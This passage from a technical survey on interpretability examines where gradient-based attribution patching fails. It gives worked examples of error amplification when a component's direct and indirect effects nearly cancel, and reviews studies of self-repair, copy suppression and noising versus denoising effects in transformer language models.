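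GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary gradients and 1.56 for the best method that averages gradients over several points. On a second measure, which ignores the signs of the estimates, GIM did only about as well as that method.

Gradient estimates are meant to approximate exact patching of one edge at a time, yet exact patching did worse than GIM in two of the three settings with results for both. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 0.85 and GIM 2.47. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, exact patching scored 1.21 and GIM 2.02 in the same model; in GPT-2, exact patching scored 2.30 and GIM 2.24. GIM cannot have done better by estimating single-edge effects more accurately, because exact patching measures those effects directly. The benchmark removes many edges at once, so it favours methods that capture joint effects, as GIM is meant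 to. GIM's high scores are therefore not evidence that it accurately estimates the effect of patching one component. Edin and colleagues themselves write that the choice between joint and individual effects depends on the causal question.

Edin and colleagues also removed GIM's changes one at a time, in a test that needs less compute and scores input tokens. They measured how far the model's output fell when they replaced the highest-scoring tokens. For Llama-3.2 1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.69. The score fell to 0.36 without the fixed denominator and to 0.45 without the halving, but only to 0.68 without the flatter softmax. Results varied across other models and datasets, and for Qwen-2.5 3B the score often rose without the fixed denominator. In general, though, the new softmax rule contributed less than the two rules that GIM takes from earlier work.

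### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps activation patching of single components as its standard. Its method, relevance patching, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a model's output backward over its inputs so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. Each activation's relevance is its value times a coefficient, which comes from a separate rule for each kind of layer.

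RelP uses this coefficient in place of the gradient. It needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching, with these changes to the backward pass:

1. At GELU, treat Φ(x) as a constant, so that the slope is Φ(x) instead of Φ(x) + x·φ(x).
2. At each normalization, treat the denominator as a constant.
3. At a gate, halve the gradient. Among the models they tested, only Qwen2 and Gemma 2 have gates.
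4. Multiply the resulting coefficient by the change in the component's activation.

Linear layers keep their ordinary gradient, and the tests used no special rule for attention.

Φ(x) equals GELU(x)/x, the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the curve. It gives the exact answer for a patch that sets the neuron's input to zero, but for other patches it can be worse than the gradient. For a patch from 1 to 1.5, the estimate is 0.421, 25% below the true change of 0.558, while the ordinary gradient is only 3% off. For a patch from −3 to 1, the estimate is 0.005 and the true change is 0.845, so the rule does not solve saturation either, though it gets the sign right. One possible advantage is that Φ(x) always lies between 0 and 1, while GELU's true slope ranges from −0.13 to 1.13. The signal therefore never changes sign or grows as it passes back through a neuron.

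Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. The score was a logit difference. The table gives the correlation with the exact effects, rounded to two decimals, in four of the eight models, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
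| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP had a higher correlation than ordinary gradients in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where both methods did well. In most models, the improvement was smallest for attention outputs, which is expected because RelP has no rule for attention. In Qwen2 7B, the largest model, RelP was better than ordinary gradients but still far from exact.

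Unlike GIM's benchmark scores, these figures are direct evidence on estimates of single-component effects, but they don't measure how many important components RelP misses. A correlation depends heavily on the few largest values, so correcting one badly estimated layer can raise it a lot. This may have happened with the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, where Nanda had found ordinary estimates poor and RelP's were visibly closer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also report no test of each rule by itself, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the GELU rule and how much from the fixed denominator.

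A second experiment used RelP to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits preserved the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found by averaging gradients over ten points, and finding them took less computation.

### Which rule for attention?

RelP's tests don't settle how the backward pass should treat attention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared two rules. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows back only through the values. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights, then passes the weights' half back to the queries and keys through a linear approximation of the softmax. The paper compared both rules with leave-one-out effects, which the researchers measured by masking one input token at a time and recording the change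 in the output of BERT, an older language model they had trained to classify text by sentiment.

On short texts from the SST dataset, the average correlation with the leave-one-out effects was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On long film reviews from IMDB, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When the constant-weight rule was applied to only some layers, most of the gain came from the middle and later ones. You et al. attribute this to errors in approximating the softmax. For example, when several logits are large and similar, the slopes differ little between positions even though masking one token may have a large effect.

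They also found that when relevance is split equally at each product, the result depends on the order of multiplication. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. If the model computes (x₁x₂)x₃, x₁ gets a relevance of 6 and x₃ gets 12. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), these two numbers swap. Yet setting any one input to zero changes y by 24 in either order. GIM's halving has the same weakness because it comes from the same rule.

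When You et al. removed many tokens in order of importance, the exact one-at-a-time measurement, leave-one-out, did not score best, as in the benchmark that Edin et al. used. On IMDB, leave-one-out scored 3.14 for how well its ranking separated important tokens from unimportant ones, while AttnLRP scored 6.36 and CP-LRP 6.75.

CP-LRP's advantage on SST applies to input tokens, which can still receive relevance through the values, but not to queries and keys as components. Treating a layer's attention weights as constants stops relevance from flowing back to its queries and keys, so their estimated effects through that layer are zero by construction. Edin and colleagues object to the rule for this reason and modify the softmax gradient instead of discarding it.

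## Why near-cancellation magnifies a small error

Away from saturation, a gradient usually gets the effect along one path right to within a few per cent. How much such an error matters depends on the other paths. Let D be a component's direct effect and let N be the rest of its total effect, so that I = D + N. N is the indirect effect plus any interaction, which makes the equation exact for any score. Now suppose the gradient gets D right and gets N wrong by a fraction e, where e = 0.04 means that the estimate of N is 4% too large in size. The estimated total is then

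Î = D + (1 + e)N = I + eN,

and its relative error is

(Î − I) / I = e · N/I.

Call |N|/|I| the amplification factor, A. With e fixed at 4%, it grows quickly as N approaches −D:

| D | N | Total | A | Relative error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 36% |
| 1 | −0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 396% |

The absolute error is about 0.04 in each of the last two rows, but the total in the last row is ten times smaller than in the row above it.

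Kramár and colleagues place the error in the indirect effect because the gradient has to pass through GELU and softmax there. The direct effect can be wrong too, since it passes through the final normalization and, if the score is a log probability, through the final softmax. If D is wrong by a fraction d and N by a fraction e, the estimate is

Î = (1 + d)I + (e − d)N.

Near-cancellation amplifies only the difference between the fractional errors in the direct and indirect effects. If both estimates are 4% too large, the total is also 4% too large, and the component keeps its place in the ranking. The harmful errors are those that affect only one route, such as an error at a neuron that only the indirect route passes through.

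### The same ratio in numerical analysis

Subtraction has this weakness wherever the inputs are approximate. If two planks are each about 250 cm long and a ruler is good to 1 cm, the measured lengths are excellent, but the measured difference between them may be worthless. Numerical analysts describe the problem with the condition number of a sum, which *Parallel Algorithms for Summing Floating-Point Numbers* (2016) defines as

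κ = Σ|xᵢ| / |Σxᵢ|,

the sum of the absolute terms divided by the absolute value of their sum. If D and N have opposite signs, κ is 2A + 1 when D is the larger and 2A − 1 when N is, so the two measures carry the same information.

Computers usually add numbers that are right to about 16 digits, with a relative rounding error of up to u = 2⁻⁵³. *QRecoupling.jl* (2026), which describes a software package for coefficients used in quantum physics, gives uκ as the typical scale of the error in a plain sum, where κ is the condition number. With a condition number of 49, the sum therefore loses fewer than two of its 16 correct digits, which few programmers would notice. In attribution patching, the terms are already wrong by a few per cent before they are added, so the same condition number can leave no correct digits.

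Repeating the sum in higher-precision arithmetic, as the package does when a sum fails its accuracy check, wouldn't help either. Higher precision reduces rounding error, but the error here comes from linearization, which replaces a curve with its tangent.

### A worked example

Let x be a component's activation and let the score be

S(x) = 1.085x − GELU(x).

The component raises the score by 1.085 per unit of x through the residual stream. A later neuron also takes x as input, and its output lowers the score. The two contributions add, so there is no interaction. The patch moves x from 2 to 3.

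The exact indirect effect is −(GELU(3) − GELU(2)) = −(2.9960 − 1.9545) = −1.0415. The gradient uses the slope at 2, which is 0.9772 + 2 × 0.0540 = 1.0852.

| | Exact | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1.0850 | 1.0850 |
| Indirect effect | −1.0415 | −1.0852 |
| Total effect | 0.0435 | −0.0002 |

The gradient overstates the indirect effect by 4.2%. The amplification factor, which is the size of the indirect effect divided by the size of the total effect, is 1.0415/0.0435 = 23.9, so the error is just over 100% of the total effect. As a result, the gradient's estimate of the total effect has the wrong sign and is about 190 times too small in magnitude.

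GELU's slope is 1.085 at the start of the patch and 1.012 at the end, so the neuron is not saturated. A researcher who examined the neuron alone would consider the linear approximation good.

### The coincidence a false negative needs

The estimate in this example nearly vanishes because the coefficient 1.085 almost equals GELU's slope at 2. With a coefficient of 1.10, the estimate would be about a quarter of the true total, and with 1.05 it would be four times as large as the true total and have the wrong sign. Near-cancellation makes the estimate unreliable, but the estimate vanishes only if the error also nearly cancels the true total.

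In the example, the ratio of the estimated total to the true one is 1 − 23.9e:

| Error in the indirect effect | Estimated total ÷ true total |
|---|---|
| −4% | 1.96 |
| 2% | 0.52 |
| 4.2% | −0.005 |
| 8% | −0.91 |
| 12% | −1.87 |

The estimate is less than a tenth of the true effect in magnitude only if e is between about 3.8% and 4.6%. An error of 8% is nearly twice as large but harms a search much less. It reverses the estimate's sign, but a ranking by absolute value would still put the component close to its correct position.

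For any amplification factor A above 1, the window for the error runs from 0.9/A to 1.1/A, and the error must move the total towards zero. The gradient therefore has to overstate N if D is larger than N, and understate it if N is larger. The error must be between 18% and 22% at A = 5, but between 0.9% and 1.1% at A = 100.

Stronger cancellation raises the risk of a miss only up to a point. Suppose e is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10% and 10%. If A is below 9, the estimate cannot miss nine tenths of a component's effect. The chance of a miss that large peaks at about 9% when A = 11, then drops to 4% at A = 24 and 1% at A = 100. Most components with A = 100 would instead get estimates that are several times too large. The even spread is an assumption to simplify the arithmetic, but the range of e that causes a miss narrows in proportion to 1/A whatever the spread.

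The worst misses that Kramár and colleagues found among neurons only partly fit this account. For the three most prominent, in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, the ratio of direct effect to total effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons that have a direct effect. A ratio of 12.2 means that N is 11.2 or 13.2 times the total, depending on whether the direct effect has the same sign as the total. If D was right, an error of about 8% or 9% in N would have reduced the estimate to zero. For the ratio of 5.35, the error would have to be 16% or 23%, which is larger than the error at a single smooth function, though errors could accumulate to that size along a path through several functions. The ratios show that the first two neurons had strongly opposed effects, but not how wrong the gradient was about each part, which the explanation also depends on.

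A large underestimate alone does not show that effects nearly cancelled. Zhang and Wang describe an attention head in GPT-2, L4H11, whose effect attribution patching underestimated by a factor of 4.4, so that the head ranked 27th instead of 7th. For an underestimate this large, the relative error e times the amplification factor A must be about 0.77. An error of 4% with an amplification factor of 19 could produce this, but so could an error of 77% in a head whose direct and indirect effects do not oppose each other at all. We can't tell which happened without measuring those effects separately.

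### How the failure changes with the prompt

Kramár and colleagues report that the cancellation failure tends to depend on the particular prompt pair. The worked example behaves the same way if the clean activation changes while the patch still adds 1:

| x before and after | True total | Estimated total | True minus estimated | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 → 2.5 | 0.0003 | −0.0425 | 0.043 | about 3,460 |
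| 1.8 → 2.8 | 0.0275 | −0.0212 | 0.049 | 38 |
| 2.0 → 3.0 | 0.0435 | −0.0002 | 0.044 | 24 |
| 2.2 → 3.2 | 0.0566 | 0.0209 | 0.036 | 18 |
| 2.5 → 3.5 | 0.0703 | 0.0474 | 0.023 | 14 |

Only the middle row is a severe false negative. The estimate falls below a tenth of the true effect when x starts in the narrow range from about 1.96 to 2.05. In the first row, the real effects cancel almost perfectly but the estimated ones don't, so the estimate is a false positive more than a hundred times too large.

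The fourth column bears on Zhang and colleagues' finding that a component's error tends to keep the same sign and a similar size across prompts within a task. A component with such a regular error can still be missed on some prompts and not others. In the table, the error always has the same sign and varies only by about a factor of two, but the false negative appears in only one row out of five, where the true total happens to equal the error. Someone who knows both the error and the true total can predict a miss.

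Zhang and colleagues also found that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. This somewhat weakens the coincidence account. If a group of components had nearly the same error, those whose true effects happened to be close to it would all get estimates near zero, so the misses on that prompt would occur together.

Averaging estimates over prompts helps, provided the researcher takes their absolute values first. Over the five rows, the true total averages 0.040. The signed estimates average 0.0009 because the positive and negative ones offset each other, while their absolute values average 0.026. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging so that estimates with opposite signs on different prompts do not hide a component.

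The choice has a cost when the true effects themselves change sign. A component that raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the others has a true average of zero, but its absolute estimates average to something large. To see how common such sign changes are, Kramár and colleagues computed for each component

1 − |ΣI| / Σ|I|,

with both sums taken over prompts. This is 1 − 1/κ for the sum of the component's effects, so it is 0 when all the effects agree in sign and 1 when they cancel completely. They describe this kind of cancellation as frequent on sentences like the one about John and Mary, but did not test how much their way of averaging improves the results.

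### Many paths

The split into D and N treats everything after the component as one block. But the gradient estimate is a sum over single paths, which Kramár and colleagues write as

Î = Σₛ Îₛ,

with one term for each subset s of the later layers. The condition number extends to this case without change. Add up the absolute contributions of all the paths, divide by the absolute total, and call the result the exposure. If no path's contribution is wrong by more than a fraction ε, the total cannot be wrong by more than ε times the exposure.

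Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and ten layers follow it. When the stream changes, each layer adds −0.1 times that change to it.

| Layers on the path | Number of paths | Combined contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 120 | −0.12 |
| 4 or more | 848 | 0.02 |

The total is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 and the absolute contributions add up to 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59, so the exposure is 7.4. The amplification factor A is only 1.9, because N already combines positive and negative paths. Splitting the effect into two parts can hide cancellation when the component is at an earlier token position. Such a component has no direct effect, so N equals I and A is always 1, however strongly its indirect routes oppose each other. If cancellation is why the estimate missed the third Pythia neuron's effect (the one with a ratio of 0), it must have been cancellation among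 indirect routes.

Exposure is an upper limit, and the real error is often well below it because paths that cross the same layer share that layer's slope, so their errors are not independent. If the gradient made every layer's response 3% too strong, −0.103 instead of −0.1, the total would be 0.337, an error of 3.3%, whereas adding up the absolute errors of the separate paths would give a limit of about 21%. The errors of one-layer and two-layer paths largely offset each other because they come from the same slopes. An error on opposing paths is therefore harmful only when the slopes are wrong on some of those paths and right, or wrong in a different way, on the paths that oppose them.

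A deep model has too many paths to compute its exposure by listing them, but most of the paths probably contribute very little. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, introduced this way of counting paths for image-recognition networks whose blocks also add their outputs to a running sum. In a network with 54 such blocks, more than 95% of the paths cross between 19 and 35 blocks. They sent gradients back along one randomly chosen path at a time and found that the gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Paths longer than about 20 blocks added almost nothing to the gradient, although there are many of them.

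If transformers are similar to the networks Veit and colleagues studied, exposure depends mostly on the direct path and on paths through a few layers. Veit and colleagues measured the size of the gradients but not whether they opposed each other, so their results don't give an estimate of exposure. Kramár and colleagues compare the same two sums, absolute path contributions and absolute total, when they argue that zeroing the gradient at one layer at a time will seldom inflate an estimate more than threefold. They consider the cancellation needed for a larger inflation possible but unlikely, and they don't measure it.

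### Does a nearly cancelled component matter?

One could object that these misses are harmless, because a component whose direct and indirect effects almost cancel hardly changes the output.

Near-cancellation makes a component's total effect small compared with its own direct effect, but a search ranks components by comparing their totals with each other. A near-cancelled total can still rank high. In the worked example, the total is 4% of the direct effect. If most neurons in the model change the score by less than 0.001, a neuron with a total of 0.0435 belongs near the top of the ranking, but an estimate of −0.0002 would place it among neurons with almost no effect. The Pythia neurons with ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 were among the most serious misses when Kramár and colleagues ranked neurons by their exact total effects.

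A component can have both a large total effect and a large amplification factor only if its direct effect is enormous. If the biggest totals in a model are around 1, a component with a total of 0.5 and an amplification factor of 100 would need a direct effect of about 50. Such components are presumably rare, so the misses that matter most probably have moderate amplification factors, perhaps between 5 and 20, and errors of 5% to 20% in the indirect effect. The two measured ratios fall in that range, but two neurons on one prompt pair are too few to establish a pattern.

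Another version of the objection is that the total effect is the wrong measure of importance, because it is small for a component whose work later layers can replace. Kramár and colleagues accept that such components could count as more false negatives, which they cannot detect by comparing their estimates with exact patching. In the worked example, the component's direct effect is 1.085, 25 times its total effect.

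But the direct effect is a poor substitute in a search, because it misses components that work only by supplying information to later ones. The two measures differed widely in a comparison in *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models (language models that score answers instead of writing them). For one pair of answers, the last three MLP layers made the largest direct contributions to the score (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but had almost no effect when patched. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer (30.31, 11.53 and 6.09), whose direct contributions did not stand out.

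Compensation by later layers can't explain this whole gap, because the MLP layer that contributes 5.60 is the last layer in the model. Even without cancellation, a component's contribution to the score is a different quantity from the change in the score that results from replacing its activation. The example is therefore good evidence against using direct contributions to find causally important components, but we can't infer from it how often near-cancellation occurs.

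The direct effect can still help identify possible false negatives. Kramár and colleagues note that it is easy to compute for all components at once, so a researcher could list the components with a large direct effect and an estimated total effect close to zero. The list would include every false negative caused by opposing direct and indirect effects. It would also include components whose effects really do cancel, and only an exact patch or a better estimate, such as one that includes the second-order term, could distinguish the two groups.

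## What exact interventions show about opposing and interacting components

Near-cancellation can hide a component only if direct and indirect effects oppose each other in trained models. Researchers can check this without gradients by comparing a component's exact total effect with its direct effect. Several groups have done so, mostly to find out whether patching is a good measure of importance.

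### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made the comparison for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The output score was the logit of the model's top answer minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For each layer at the final position they measured two effects:

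- direct effect: apply the final linear map to that layer's output alone, with the normalization denominator fixed at its clean value
- total effect: replace the layer's output with its value on another prompt and recompute everything after it

The second measurement is activation patching in the noising direction. Researchers usually call it ablation when the replacement serves only to remove the component's contribution. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

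For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer reduced the logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also changes the input of later layers. Summed over all later layers, the changes in direct effects partly compensated for the loss. This compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and the last layers had little besides a direct effect, so there was not much for compensation to oppose at either end of the model.

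The compensation had two sources. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect. In the clean run, some later MLP layers lowered the logit of the top answer, an effect called erasure. After the ablation, these layers lowered it less, and at layer 23 this accounted for almost all of the compensation. Dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, can't explain either source, because this model was trained without it.

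Erasure and takeover should cause different errors in a gradient estimate. If a component contributes x to a logit and a later MLP layer erases part of this by contributing −0.7x, the gradient includes both effects, because the erasure is already active in the clean run. The estimate per unit of x is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so a small error in either slope becomes a larger relative error in the total. A backup layer contributes little while the earlier component works normally and takes over only after a large change, so its slope at the clean run may be close to zero. In that case, the gradient misses the compensation and overestimates the total effect, which is the error Nanda expected for backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Erasure is therefore more likely than takeover to cause false negatives.

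Even so, 70% compensation is too little to cause many of them. If later layers restore a fraction c of a direct effect, the amplification factor is c / |1 − c|:

| Share of direct effect restored | Amplification factor | Error in the total from a 4% error in the indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 9% |
| 90% | 9 | 36% |
| 95% | 19 | 76% |
| 110% | 11 | 44% |

A severe miss occurs only when compensation for a component on a particular prompt is almost complete or slightly more than complete. An average over prompts doesn't show how often that happens.

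### Self-repair of single heads

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of the model's training text, and repeated the experiment on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

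Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, and it was usually incomplete. The amount varied enormously between tokens, even for the same head. Later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, in which case the model did better without the head. The direct effect of head L20H14 in Pythia-410M (layer 20, head 14) on a token was often large but did not predict the change in the logit at all. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some heads may be almost fully repaired. The missing correlation is weak evidence for that, since partial repair that varies widely would also weaken the correlation.

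Variation in repair matters more for gradient estimates than the average does. If repair of a head averages 70% but ranges from 40% to 120% across tokens, it must come close to 100% on some of them. This fits Kramár and colleagues' observation that cancellation failures tend to depend on the prompt pair.

Part of the repair involves no later layer at all. Let S be the final normalization denominator in the clean run and S′ its value after the ablation. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

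Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the clean denominator. S′ is usually smaller than S, so normalization enlarges what remains. Take a clean logit of 10, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a head that contributes 0.5. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in the denominator makes up for 38% of the head's contribution. In one head of Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

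Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models and layers, normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They call this figure directional, which is reasonable because it covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head has its largest direct effect, and because they limited each token's share to between 0% and 100% after finding that the raw ratios were often extreme. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

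The opposition between direct and indirect effects also depends on how the direct effect is defined. Rushing and Nanda hold the denominator fixed when they compute the direct effect. If the denominator can respond to the head's own change, as in G(r + d) − G(r), this part of the repair belongs to the direct effect, and the opposition is weaker than the self-repair figures suggest.

Most of the remaining traced repair came from a few neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons often lowered the correct token's logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation, like the erasing MLP layers in Chinchilla. The neurons that did this varied with the prompt. The contributions of about 40% of the layer's neurons also changed slightly, some up and some down,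 and these changes largely offset each other. Parts of a component's indirect effect can thus cancel each other even when its direct and indirect effects do not.

Two things limit how far these results generalize. The replacement activations came from unrelated text, which usually changes a head's output more than a matched contrast prompt would. Rushing and Nanda remark that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired, but this is an impression they report without measurements.

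### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traces opposition of this kind to a mechanism in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love". Head L10H7 attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything from the head's output except this suppression, 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained, averaged over a large sample of web text.

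A head that copies a word from the context directly raises that word's logit, but it also indirectly lowers it through L10H7. The more strongly the head raises the logit, the more L10H7 lowers it. The indirect effect passes through L10H7's query and softmax, where the gradient can be wrong, while the direct effect bypasses both. When the two effects nearly cancel, an error in the indirect effect alone can be large relative to the total effect.

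McDougall and colleagues measured how much of self-repair this explains, using the sentences about John and Mary. They ablated the three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, all at once and compared every later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the total increase. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which had contributed little before the ablation and then began to copy the name themselves. The 39% figure comes from removing three heads at once in one model on one task, so suppression may matter more or less elsewhere.

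Vaidvanathan and colleagues later confirmed with exact patching that the suppression depends on the name movers. L10H7 lowered the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raised it by 0.27 after they ablated the name movers.

### Opposing contributions between layers and paths

Opposition also appears in the vectors that layers write to the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of adjacent layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. A common cause could produce this pattern, so they scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew nearly linearly with the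 size of this contribution. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing vector.

This shows that layers respond to each other, but a cosine between two vectors doesn't measure their effect on the output. The next layer may reverse a direction that has no influence on the score. GPT-2, one of the two families without systematic reversal between neighbouring layers, still has copy suppression and self-repair, so opposing effects on the output don't require such reversal.

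*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained at Anthropic. The model has no normalization, so its logits are exact sums of contributions from three paths: directly from the input, through attention and through the MLP. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The direct path contributes most to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION", but "E" scores fairly high on all three and has the highest total.

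Turner and colleagues found the closest cancellation in the input to a feature that responds to line breaks. The feature is a unit they trained to stand in for part of the MLP. Information about a token's position reaches it both directly and through attention. Across 271 texts, the attention contribution fell by 0.993 for each unit increase in the direct contribution. The fit had an r² of 0.912, which implies that the sum still varied by about 30% as much as either path did, so the cancellation was less complete than the slope suggests. That gives an amplification factor of roughly 3. Because the sum was close to constant, position had little effect on when the feature responded. Turner and colleagues calculated these contributions from the model's weights and activations and did not ablate the paths. They examined this feature closely because its largest weights were misleading.

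Across these studies, opposing contributions appear common in language models, from individual neurons to whole layers. The studies don't show that this opposition causes any particular gradient estimate to fail, which would also require knowing the gradient's error on each route. McGrath, Rushing, McDougall and their colleagues measured exact effects and did not compare them with attribution patching.

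### Two exact effects for one head

Exact measurements can also disagree with each other. The noising and denoising effects of a component differ by its interaction with the bypass. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the size of this interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

As before, δ_M and δ_B are the changes in what the component and its bypass add to the residual stream. Ψ is the score as a function of that stream, and the last factor is the greatest curvature of Ψ in any direction, anywhere in the region between the four runs. When a head's patched activation was moved in steps from its clean value to its contrast value, the interaction grew about linearly, as expected from the formula when only one of the two changes grows.

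They then ranked all attention heads by their average effect under noising and again under denoising, using exact patching throughout:

| Task | Contrast prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
| John and Mary | the two names swap | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
| A war's end year | the start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
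| John and Mary | three different new names | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| John and Mary | three different new names | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| A war's end year | the start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The correlation falls as the prompts become less alike, which fits the bound, but the bound doesn't explain why it also falls in larger models. The lowest correlations may overstate the practical disagreement, because most heads have almost no effect on a given task, and two rankings can order those heads very differently while agreeing on the important ones.

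In GPT-2 Small, however, the ranking of the important heads also changes. The next table uses the John and Mary task with three new names in the contrast prompt. A positive number means the head's clean activation raises the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

| Head | Role | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
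| L9H6 | copies the right name | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | backup for copying | 0.113 | 0.481 | −0.368 |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | 1.082 | 0.020 | 1.062 |
| L4H11 | attends to the previous token | 0.451 | 0.001 | 0.451 |

L9H9 ranks first among all 144 heads under denoising but twelfth under noising. Copy suppression probably explains part of the gap. In the clean run, removing L9H9's output also removes one of the signals that cause L10H7 to suppress the name. In the contrast run, the name that L9H9's patched output promotes usually doesn't occur in the text, so L10H7 has no earlier occurrence to attend to and the patch keeps more of its effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't test this explanation, and their figures don't separate each head's direct effect from its indirect effect.

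L5H5 and L4H11 show the reverse. They help the model detect which name appears twice. Patching their clean outputs into the contrast prompt, which repeats no name, does almost nothing because the rest of the circuit isn't in a state to use them. Noising ranks all nine heads with such supporting roles in the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit, while denoising ranks only one of them there, L5H5, in nineteenth place.

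Some of the reported changes in rank depend on whether heads are ranked by signed effect or by absolute value. Vaidvanathan and colleagues rank heads from the most positive effect to the most negative, so L9H6 falls from second under denoising to 142nd under noising. Kramár and colleagues rank by absolute value, which would put L9H6's noising effect of −0.473 in ninth place. A search by absolute value would therefore still find L9H6, although the negative sign would suggest that the head harms the task. Under denoising, either ordering would miss L5H5, or at least place it far below its rank under noising.

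### What backup heads do

The researchers who first mapped this circuit found its backup heads by knocking out the name movers together. They labelled eight heads as backups and described four of them as similar to name movers. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' results, all four have negative interactions and fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising.

Three of the four heads do not take over when the name movers are gone. Their noising effects are almost the same whether or not the name movers are present, differing by at most 0.02. Other heads from the original list do take over. Without the name movers, the effect of L10H2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Yet both have small interactions with the rest of the model as a whole, −0.07 for L10H2 and almost zero for L11H2.

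So a head's interaction with the entire model doesn't show whether it acts as a backup; a researcher has to ablate the heads it might replace. The original study selected backups by their direct effects after the knockout and used average activations as replacements, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured total effects and used activations from a specific contrast prompt. These differences may explain part of the disagreement about the three heads.

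### Removing 144 heads does less damage than removing 26

Interactions between groups of heads can be large enough to reverse the sign of a group's effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched different sets of heads in GPT-2 Small and recorded how far the logit difference fell, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs:

| Heads patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| the 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
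| the 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
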